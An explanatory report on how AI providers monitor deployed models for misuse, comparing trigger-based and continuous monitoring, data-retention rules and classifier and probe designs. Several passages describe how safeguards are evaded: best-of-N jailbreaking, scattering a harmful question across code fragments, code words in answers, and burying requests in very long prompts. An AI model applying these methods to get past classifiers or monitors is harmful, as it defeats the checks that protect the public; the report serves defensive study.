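# Trigger-based and continuous monitoring of deployed AI models for misuse

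## What misuse monitoring is and how the two designs differ

Misuse monitoring means finding and stopping people who use an AI model for fraud, hacking, weapons development or violence. It takes place on live traffic after a model's release, unlike the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and the tests that a company runs before launch. The provider, which is the company that runs the model, does the monitoring. OpenAI (which runs ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all monitor their traffic, and so do Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to models through their cloud platforms.

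Providers disagree about how much text misuse monitoring requires. Under trigger-based monitoring, the provider keeps text or examines it further only after an automated signal marks something as suspicious. Under continuous monitoring, the provider keeps all conversations for a set period and analyses them together, whether or not anything looked wrong. In 2026 this difference became a selling point. On June 9 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its strongest models, even for businesses whose arrangements had previously ruled out storage. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it believed a new technique would let it safely serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data.

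### What providers look for, and why refusals are not enough

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, the misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* adds child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and attempts to bypass a model's protections. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company also watches for users who may be planning to attack other people.

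Much of this activity looks routine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, whose workers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and prepare daily reports on their victims. A few gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

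Models already refuse many harmful requests, but a refusal ends one exchange and leaves the user free to rephrase or go elsewhere. In the same OpenAI report, a user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but this apparently prevented little. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, and OpenAI's investigators gathered from these that the campaign had gone ahead without the model, as part of a programme with at least hundreds of staff.

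Some misuse consists of requests that look harmless individually. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the model refused direct requests for malicious software from accounts that OpenAI tied to Russian-speaking criminal groups. The operator instead asked for separate pieces of code that were harmless in themselves, and probably assembled them elsewhere. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic give a plainer example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A request to click a button on a website may come from a developer testing a page or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and the request alone does not show which. For this reason, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach built on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

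Someone else can also misuse an honest customer's account. Anthropic's investigators found that criminals had stolen a company's API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the model, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A change in how an account is used may reveal such a theft even when the wording of any single prompt would not.

All these cases come from providers' own reports, so they include only misuse that somebody caught. They show that refusals don't stop all misuse, but they can't show how much gets through.

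### The path of a request

When a user sends a prompt, one or more classifiers score the text before or while the model answers. A classifier is a program that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a harmful category, such as malware or fraud. Anthropic explains in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its classifiers are versions of Claude. Several can run at once, each detecting a different type of harm. When a score passes a threshold, the system flags the conversation or the account.

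A flag can have an immediate effect. Anthropic's system may add instructions that steer the model's answer away from harm, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer. In ChatGPT, the usual result is a warning or a block, and rarely a ban, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. The classifiers check both the prompt and the model's answer. If they flag nothing, the user receives the answer without noticing the check.

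The slower part of monitoring comes afterwards. The provider may log the prompt and the answer, along with data such as the classifiers' scores. Other programs then look for signs of misuse across many requests. Microsoft says its algorithms search a customer's use for signs of recurring abuse. When they find some, the system may select a sample of that customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models review the sample by default, and people step in where necessary.

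Human review means that a person reads flagged text and confirms or dismisses the flag. At OpenAI, a trained reviewer looks at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the case, escalate it for closer examination or find a violation that leads to a ban, which the user can appeal. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation. If OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it makes a referral, which is a report to the police on the provider's own initiative. The provider deletes unflagged text at the end of the retention window, the period for which it stores prompts and answers.

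Some cases begin with an outside lead rather than a classifier. OpenAI accepts reports from users, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside intelligence partners and open sources among its investigators' sources of leads. An outside lead is more useful if the relevant conversations are still stored when it arrives.

### Four choices inside one word

Monitoring involves four choices: what machines scan, what the provider stores and for how long, what its systems analyse together, and what a person reads. A provider can be broad in some of these choices and restrictive in others, so knowing only that a company monitors its users tells a reader very little.

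Scanning is close to universal and continues even under zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers after replying. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the page that lists the models under its 30-day rule, states that real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, including that of customers with ZDR. OpenAI also runs automated checks on ZDR traffic, one interaction at a time. As an exception to ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its scanners mark as possible child sexual abuse material and has staff examine them.

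A provider can store fewer prompts but keep them for longer. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets a retention limit of 90 days for prompts logged after a classifier fires, and 30 days for models on which Google Cloud logs everything.

Storing conversations is also different from analyzing them together. Even a complete log does not help detect more misuse unless a program searches across it. Cross-session analysis is the automated analysis of many conversations or accounts together to find patterns that no single one shows. It needs some record of the past, but not always the full text. An aggregate signal, such as a count of refusals per account, can still trigger a flag after the text has been deleted.

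Human review is the rarest of the four. According to Sumers and colleagues, staff do not read traffic that no classifier has flagged because doing so may invade users' privacy and there is far too much of it. By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the conversations stored under the 30-day rule, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Microsoft's reviewers can access only text that its system has flagged or that is part of a potentially abusive pattern.

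### Where the designs part

Both designs usually scan every request by machine, and in neither do people read everything. They differ in how they treat text that raised no flag. A trigger-based system does not keep that text, so it cannot be re-examined in light of later evidence. A continuous system keeps it for the length of the window and can compare it with requests from other days and other accounts, so a prompt that looked innocent at first may later count as evidence.

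The same company may use both designs. Google Cloud logs prompts for its ordinary models only when classifiers detect suspicious activity, but it logs all prompts and answers for models it designates "Advanced AI", which include Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, also keeps classifier-flagged traffic for most OpenAI models and all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

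Anthropic defends the continuous design by arguing that some attacks are visible only across multiple requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get through. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company says that scoring each interaction and immediately discarding it "is not sufficient". OpenAI mostly agrees, acknowledging in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for ZDR customers judge each interaction separately, while some serious risks become visible only across several. Both companies also offer business customers a way to keep the text on their own infrastructure while an automated system compares the interactions. Neither announcement gives a measured detection rate, so they don't show how many more attacks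 a continuous system finds.

Several arrangements lie between the two designs. OpenAI's rules for one of its newer business services allow it to keep flagged text together with a sample of the rest. The sample lets automated reviewers see some of the traffic that the classifiers passed, though they will miss any pattern whose parts fall mostly outside it. A provider can also keep everything but bar its own staff from reading it. Google Cloud does this for customers with a negotiated master agreement who use a version of Gemini 4 that is more permissive on cybersecurity. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards go further with customer-held storage, which keeps the text in the business customer's own cloud account. At the minimal end, Microsoft lets approved customers switch off storage and human review, though automated checks at the moment of use may continue.

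| Design | What machines scan | What remains in storage | What systems analyse together | What the provider's staff read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan only | Every request | No text, with narrow exceptions | Aggregate signals at most | No text, with the same exceptions |
| Trigger-based | Every request | Flagged text | Flagged text and aggregate signals | Some flagged text |
| Flagged text plus a sample | Every request | Flagged text and a share of the rest | The stored text | Some flagged text or none, depending on the contract |
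| Continuous | Every request | All text, for a set period | All stored text | Some flagged text |
| Continuous without staff access | Every request | All text, for a set period, sometimes in the customer's own account | All stored text | None, unless the customer shares it or the law requires review |

OpenAI's default rules for business developers show why all four columns are needed to describe a design. The company keeps logs of all use for up to 30 days, which matches the continuous row on storage. But whether the design is fully continuous depends on how much of that log the company's systems analyse together.

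### Four surfaces

How a provider treats a conversation also depends on the product the user chose. On consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai, the provider generally stores conversations already. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* allows the company to monitor any content users submit, for purposes that include preventing fraud and misuse, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to consumer plans. Anthropic's June change did not affect consumers, because the company already kept their prompts and answers. The debate over the two designs is therefore mostly about business traffic.

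Businesses often use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. One API account may carry requests from thousands of people whom the provider cannot tell apart. When OpenAI grants such a customer zero data retention (ZDR), it makes the customer responsible for making sure its users follow the rules.

Enterprise plans give a company's employees access to the provider's finished products, and data retention terms can differ between products on the same plan. Before June 2026, an organisation on Claude Enterprise could have zero data retention (ZDR) for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the chat product kept conversations by default.

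When customers buy access to a model through a cloud company, it is harder to tell who may read their text. AWS has a mode in which its own staff do any human review and the model's maker sees nothing. Microsoft does not make prompts available to OpenAI. But Google Cloud requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to share their data with Anthropic, because Anthropic's terms require it. Google Cloud also logs prompts for its ordinary models, though customers with a master agreement are exempt by default.

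### How to compare them

Four tests serve to compare the designs: detection, resistance to evasion, legality and trust.

Recall is the share of actual misuse that a system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are actual misuse. Suppose 100 conversations in a million involve misuse, and a system flags 200 conversations, of which 80 are misuse. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 40 percent. The base rate, the share of all conversations that are actual misuse, is one in 10,000 here, and a rate that low makes good precision hard to reach even for an accurate classifier. Recall is harder to measure than precision because it depends on knowing about misuse that nobody flagged. Sumers and colleagues checked their system's harm ratings against human judgment, which works well for cases that reach a reviewer and less well for those that never do.

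A monitoring system that catches careless offenders may miss those who study it, so resistance to evasion needs to be tested separately. An offender can split a task into parts that look innocent, spread it over several accounts or move some of it to another provider's model. OpenAI has seen operators use different models at different stages of their work, and no single provider's log can contain all of that activity.

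Legality covers what privacy and communications law allows a provider to keep, search and give to the police, and what it requires the provider to report. Trust concerns whether people will keep using a service under these conditions. Anthropic found that the businesses it consulted generally understood the reasons for keeping data, but many, especially in regulated industries, still found it difficult to use models that required it.

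## How classifiers decide which conversations to flag

A trigger-based design depends almost entirely on its classifiers' scores and on where the provider sets the threshold, because nobody can later review text that scored below it.

### From text to action

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memory as well as the user's latest message. A user can therefore trigger a block with a document that somebody else wrote.

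If the classifier's score for the text is below the threshold, the provider sends the answer as usual. If the score is higher, the provider can block the answer, hand the request to a weaker model, or send the answer and flag the conversation for later review. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's options for prompts about hacking as allow, monitor or block.

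A flagged request to Fable usually goes to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models, which answers in the same conversation under a notice that the model has changed. Opus 5 answers requests about biology and chemistry, and the older Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive hacking. Users can turn this switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Developers who use the API must set up a fallback themselves. Until they do, the model stops when a request is flagged.

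A fallback makes a false flag less harmful. A student with an innocent biology question gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, so the provider can set a lower threshold for flagging than if every flag led to a ban.

### Checks during the answer and checks afterwards

A real-time classifier has to judge an answer before the model has finished writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that updates its score after every token (a word or piece of a word) to estimate whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses the threshold at any point, the system cuts the answer off, but it cannot take back what the user has already seen. A fault in the test system let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, and one apparently successful attack turned out to depend on this fault.

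Cost is the other constraint. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking every request with a second model as capable as the first could double the expense.

A check that runs afterwards has the whole conversation and no user waiting for it, so it can use a larger model and take in more context. It cannot stop the answer it examines, but it can lead to action against the account. Anthropic treats this offline monitoring as a separate layer that complements its classifiers. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said it probably could not prevent every jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), and aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

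### Training a classifier from written rules

Misuse is rare and varied, so a provider has few real examples to train on. Sharma and colleagues generated examples from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and what it should stop. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers added variations by translating and paraphrasing these and by wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

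The finished system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people to attack it and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on nearly all of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and none of them got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

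That prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers trained a more practical version. In an automated test, it stopped over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, however, so the paper does not show that one system can both resist those attacks and keep the rise in refusals that small.

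### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Further testing of the two-classifier design found weaknesses that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts into two kinds. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across harmless-looking text, for example as fragments of a computer program, and tell the model to reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that never saw the prompt.

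These tricks also worsen the answers the attacker gets. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent normally, but 32.3 percent under one such attack and 49 percent under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

An exchange classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and takes the prompt into account. This makes it easier to spot a question split into scattered parts, because the model starts putting them together in its answer. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on this system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system. A weakness counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the exchange classifier cost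 about 50 percent more to run, so it was poorly suited to checking every request.

### Probes and cascades

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which encode information about the text so far. A probe is a small program that uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

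Training a probe to judge unfinished text is difficult because the training labels mark only whether a whole exchange was harmful. If a harmful conversation and a harmless one open with the same innocent paragraph, a naive probe would learn to treat that paragraph as somewhat suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the passages the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trigger a flag. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it the most.

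In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute examines everything and passes suspicious cases to a second stage that uses more. Only the second stage can lead to a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable at the first. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a related arrangement, in which a fast filter picks out conversations about biology for closer checking. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak rather than a topic.

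In Anthropic's final design, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe's 55 percent of the weight. This helps because a probe and a separate classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do.

| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
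|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is certain, but the security gain is less so because the counts are so small. At the older design's rate, testers would have found only about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either cascade, but experts outside the programme found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

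Most of the drop in the refusal rate came before the new architecture. The researchers compare their rate of 0.05 percent, measured on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had already reached 0.073 percent.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect harmful hacking requests, which closely resemble the everyday questions of security staff and programmers. Their probes examine only prompts. Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a harmful request buried in hundreds of thousands of words of code barely changes the average. Such a probe missed 99 percent of the attacks hidden in very long prompts.

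The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of harmless long prompts. Taking the maximum can also produce many false alarms, because a long prompt offers many chances for one. Another probe that used a maximum missed no long attacks but flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts.

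On short prompts, the preferred probe did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier. Each missed 8.6 percent of ordinary attacks, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The probe did worse than Flash on conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, missing 26 percent of attacks compared with Flash's 14 percent. When another model disguised the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42 percent and Flash missed 21 percent.

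In Google's cascade, the probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. This pairing made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The findings informed the probes Google has since put into Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets, not from the deployed system. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

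### What happens when misuse is rare

A classifier with a low error rate can still produce a large number of false flags. Suppose a hypothetical provider handles 100 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 1,000, involves misuse.

The first stage of the provider's cascade has a recall of 95 percent, so it catches 950 of the 1,000 cases. It also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the nearly 100 million harmless conversations, or about 500,000. Its precision is 950 divided by about 501,000, or 0.19 percent, which means fewer than 1 in 500 flags are correct.

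The second stage examines only those 501,000 conversations. With a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it flags 855 real cases and about 5,000 false ones. This raises precision to about 15 percent but lowers overall recall to 85.5 percent, because the first stage missed 50 real cases and the second missed another 95.

Lowering a threshold catches more misuse and more innocent users with it. The table moves one threshold at a time, again with invented rates.

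| Threshold setting (recall, false-positive rate) | Conversations reaching stage two | Misuse flagged | False flags | Precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 501,000 | 855 | 5,000 | 15% | 85.5% |
| Stage one lower (99%, 2%) | 2,001,000 | 891 | 20,000 | 4% | 89.1% |
| Stage one higher (80%, 0.1%) | 101,000 | 720 | 1,000 | 42% | 72% |
| Stage two lower (96%, 5%) | 501,000 | 912 | 25,000 | 3.5% | 91.2% |
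| Stage two higher (80%, 0.2%) | 501,000 | 760 | 1,000 | 43% | 76% |

Overall recall can never exceed the recall of stage one, because the more accurate second classifier never receives the conversations that the first one clears. This is a reason to set the first threshold low and accept the extra second-stage work. Anthropic's probe sends 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, about eleven times the share in the starting example.

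Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If misuse were ten times as common, the same two stages would reach a precision of 63 percent. If it occurred in one case in a million, precision would be below 2 percent. A classifier that works well against a common kind of abuse may therefore produce flags that are nearly useless as grounds for action against a very rare kind, even if its error rates are the same for both.

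The example assumes that the second stage wrongly flags only 1 percent of the harmless conversations it receives. That is optimistic, because the harmless conversations that stage one passes on are the ones that look most like misuse. In the Google DeepMind tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary short prompts and 14 percent of harmless questions about security. If the second stage wrongly flagged 14 percent of the harmless conversations it received, it would produce about 70,000 false flags a day, and precision would fall to 1.2 percent.

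When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they counted a rise in the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as an equal rise in the share of attacks missed. Even this weighting would still justify up to 10,000 extra false flags to catch one more case of misuse at the example's base rate.

### How often Claude Fable falls back

For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag many requests that it considered likely to be benign, a buffer that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the threshold then reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made this margin larger than in any earlier launch so that it could release the model without waiting for more precise classifiers.

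At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. An average like this hides large differences between users. Digital Applied (2026), citing the model's system card, reports that 20.9 percent of trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Long tasks give a classifier many chances to fire. If a check misfired independently on 0.5 percent of steps, it would interrupt about a fifth of 47-step tasks.

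According to Anthropic, a bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of early testing of the safeguards, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

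A provider can also reduce false flags without lowering recall by making the classifier better at distinguishing harmful conversations from harmless ones. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, in August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in testing. Most of the improvement was for people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks.

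Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model in two configurations, with additional safeguards on Fable. A difference between their scores on harmless tasks therefore shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post by the blogger paddo (2026), reports a 5.1-point difference on Terminal-Bench, even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. It also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the weaker fallback model. So a fallback limits what an attacker can get, but the fallback model needs its own safeguards.

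*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests in November, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before. The figure is relative, so it does not measure how often users of Fable 5.2 get a fallback.

Whether users can see the safeguard also affects where the threshold has to be. At launch, Fable 5 had hidden safeguards against some requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly and cause few false positives. After protests, Anthropic made the safeguards visible, apologised, and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as a result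 of its work on the classifiers. It has also made probing more expensive by charging for some requests that it refuses before giving any answer. These charges apply in the categories where its classifiers make the fewest false flags, which do not include hacking.

### What one conversation can show

A single-conversation trigger works best when the text is strong evidence of misuse no matter who wrote it. Anthropic puts requests to build ransomware or sabotage a water supply in this group because answering them would help attackers far more than defenders. The trigger also suits conversations about weapons of mass destruction. Sharma and colleagues argue that a beginner needs detailed and reliable answers to many questions, and each question gives the classifier another chance to interrupt the project.

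The trigger does much worse when the meaning of a request depends on who is asking. A criminal and a paid security tester may send identical prompts for help writing an exploit or breaking into a network. Fable blocks most such work for everyone. More precise decisions need information from outside the conversation. Anthropic is starting to use signals about an account's trustworthiness in its checks on Opus 5 and 5.5. Organisations can also apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes for security and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

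Fraud is hard to flag for similar reasons. A romance scammer's request to translate an affectionate message looks like anyone else's, and Anthropic's hacking classifiers do not cover scams unless they involve malware or other hacking. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because it would also flag everyone else who translates affectionate messages.

Misuse that unfolds slowly is also harder to catch. The Gemini probe missed 26 percent of gradually escalating conversations, even though each conversation contained all the evidence. An exchange classifier can detect a question scattered in pieces when the model reassembles it, but not when the user assembles the pieces elsewhere, as the malware operator in OpenAI's report probably did after asking for harmless pieces of code.

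## What providers store, for how long, and who is exempt

A provider can connect the harmless-looking pieces of a malicious project only if it still has the earlier pieces when the later ones arrive. Whether it does depends on its retention rules, which vary by product, model and customer. A provider may keep flagged text for longer, even if it already stores everything.

Providers also store text for reasons unrelated to misuse. OpenAI's developer documentation separates abuse monitoring logs, which help the company enforce its rules, from application state, which is data a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file. An exemption from the logs does not necessarily cover application state.

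### OpenAI's API

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, answers and data derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. It keeps no monitoring logs for a few services, including audio transcription and the moderation tool that developers use to screen text.

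Customers can apply for two exemptions, Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR, and OpenAI decides who gets them. Both keep prompts and answers out of the monitoring logs, so they have the same effect on misuse monitoring. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves features that store data working as usual, while ZDR also stops customers from saving responses through the main text services. A company can use either exemption for its whole organisation or for a single project. Some features, such as saved conversations and uploaded files, do not qualify for ZDR and can hold text until the customer deletes it.

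Customers who want OpenAI to store their data outside the United States need approval for special retention controls, so the ordinary 30-day log is not available to them.

Under a rule called Safety Retention, OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a specific customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep text that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that text. Retention of everything else does not change. Safety Retention therefore moves a ZDR customer to trigger-based rather than continuous monitoring.

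OpenAI must warn the customer in writing first. If the customer were the offender, they would learn that OpenAI was watching, and the text from before the notice would already be gone. The rule should work better against a thief using a stolen API key, or one dishonest user among a customer's thousands of users, because the notice goes to the customer and not the offender. OpenAI may also move a customer to Private Retention, under which it stores encrypted logs that its staff cannot read unless the law requires it.

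### Google's two services

Google sells its Gemini models to developers in two ways, with very different monitoring rules. On the Gemini API, under its *Abuse monitoring* policy, Google keeps all prompts, any context sent with them, and all outputs for 55 days. Authorised employees may read what the automated systems flag, and a project that repeatedly looks suspicious may also go to manual review. The policy offers no opt-out.

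In an email quoted in Willison's *Preview*, Google announced that it would extend this rule to paying customers, logging their prompts and responses from December 13, 2024. The email called such logging standard practice across the industry, which was a fair description of OpenAI's default but not of Google's own cloud business.

On Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), Google may log a customer's prompts for ordinary Gemini models only after a classifier detects suspicious activity, and it can keep them for up to 90 days. This trigger-based service therefore stores far less text than the Gemini API but may hold it for longer, which gives investigators more time with each suspicious case.

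These terms have become stricter. In August 2025, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* set the limit at 30 days, exempted customers who paid by invoice, and let others request an exemption through a form. A version from earlier in 2026 still offered the form, but the current one does not mention it. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement remain exempt by default. For them, a classifier can scan and flag prompts without triggering logging.

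Google Cloud continuously monitors the models it designates "Advanced AI" and stores every prompt and answer for 30 days. The list began with Anthropic's models and now also includes OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families. It also covers some less powerful Claude models when a customer uses them under Anthropic's programme for verified security work. A user with the right permissions must accept the extra terms once for each project, and a company's administrators can prevent staff from doing so. For other partner and open models, Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default.

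### Microsoft Azure

As of July 2025, Microsoft's rules for OpenAI models on Azure are trigger-based. The system scores a customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, raise the score.

The monitoring system does not store the text that its AI reviewer reads. A Microsoft employee may take over the review if the automated system is unavailable or its confidence score is too low. The employee needs a manager's approval for each period of access and must use a secured workstation. For services that customers run in the European Economic Area, the human reviewers are also located there.

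Microsoft lets customers with highly confidential data apply for modified abuse monitoring, which rules out human review. It warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. Providers rarely admit this drawback of exemptions, though Microsoft does not estimate how large it is. Microsoft still notifies exempt customers when it detects possible abuse, and expects them to respond if they want to avoid a service interruption.

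### How Anthropic ended zero retention for its strongest models

In contrast to these exemptions, Anthropic announced on June 9, 2026, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it would require 30 days' retention of all traffic on these two models and on future models of similar or greater capability. The rule applied on both Anthropic's own platform and its cloud partners' platforms.

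It affected customers with ZDR workspaces on Anthropic's developer platform, those using Claude Code with ZDR under an enterprise plan, and those with ZDR through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could keep ZDR for older Claude models, but a workspace with ZDR could not access Fable, so customers had to turn on storage wherever they wanted the new model. On Azure, this meant setting up a separate subscription. A company could therefore limit storage to one team.

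Anthropic calls the affected models "covered models". It selects models whose capabilities are well beyond those of earlier generations and create a higher risk if misused. By November, the covered models were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

#### The reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that it could detect some attacks, including espionage and data extortion campaigns, only by examining many requests together. In its June announcement, the company also said that stored traffic would help it find and reduce false flags. This mattered to customers because Anthropic had tuned Fable 5's safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes flagged harmless requests.

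In September, Anthropic also cited the theft of business customers' credentials. This argument applies even to a customer whose own staff are entirely trustworthy.

None of this explains why the window should be 30 days. A misuse campaign can last much longer, and a system with that window cannot compare the text of two requests sent six weeks apart unless an earlier flag caused the first to be kept.

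#### Access controls, and how their wording changed

Anthropic promised in June to use the stored data only for safety and not to train new Claude models on it. It also promised to log all human access and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Eligible organisations could add their own encryption keys and receive records of who had opened their data.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the first version of the detailed rules let employees open a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Reviewers' tools prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading anything.

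Anthropic's later version, renamed to refer to covered models, is more loosely worded. It still says that no staff can read conversations by default, and it keeps the small group of approved reviewers and the log they cannot alter. But it now gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of how a review can begin, whereas the June text listed the only two ways. It also omits the sentence about the reviewers' tools.

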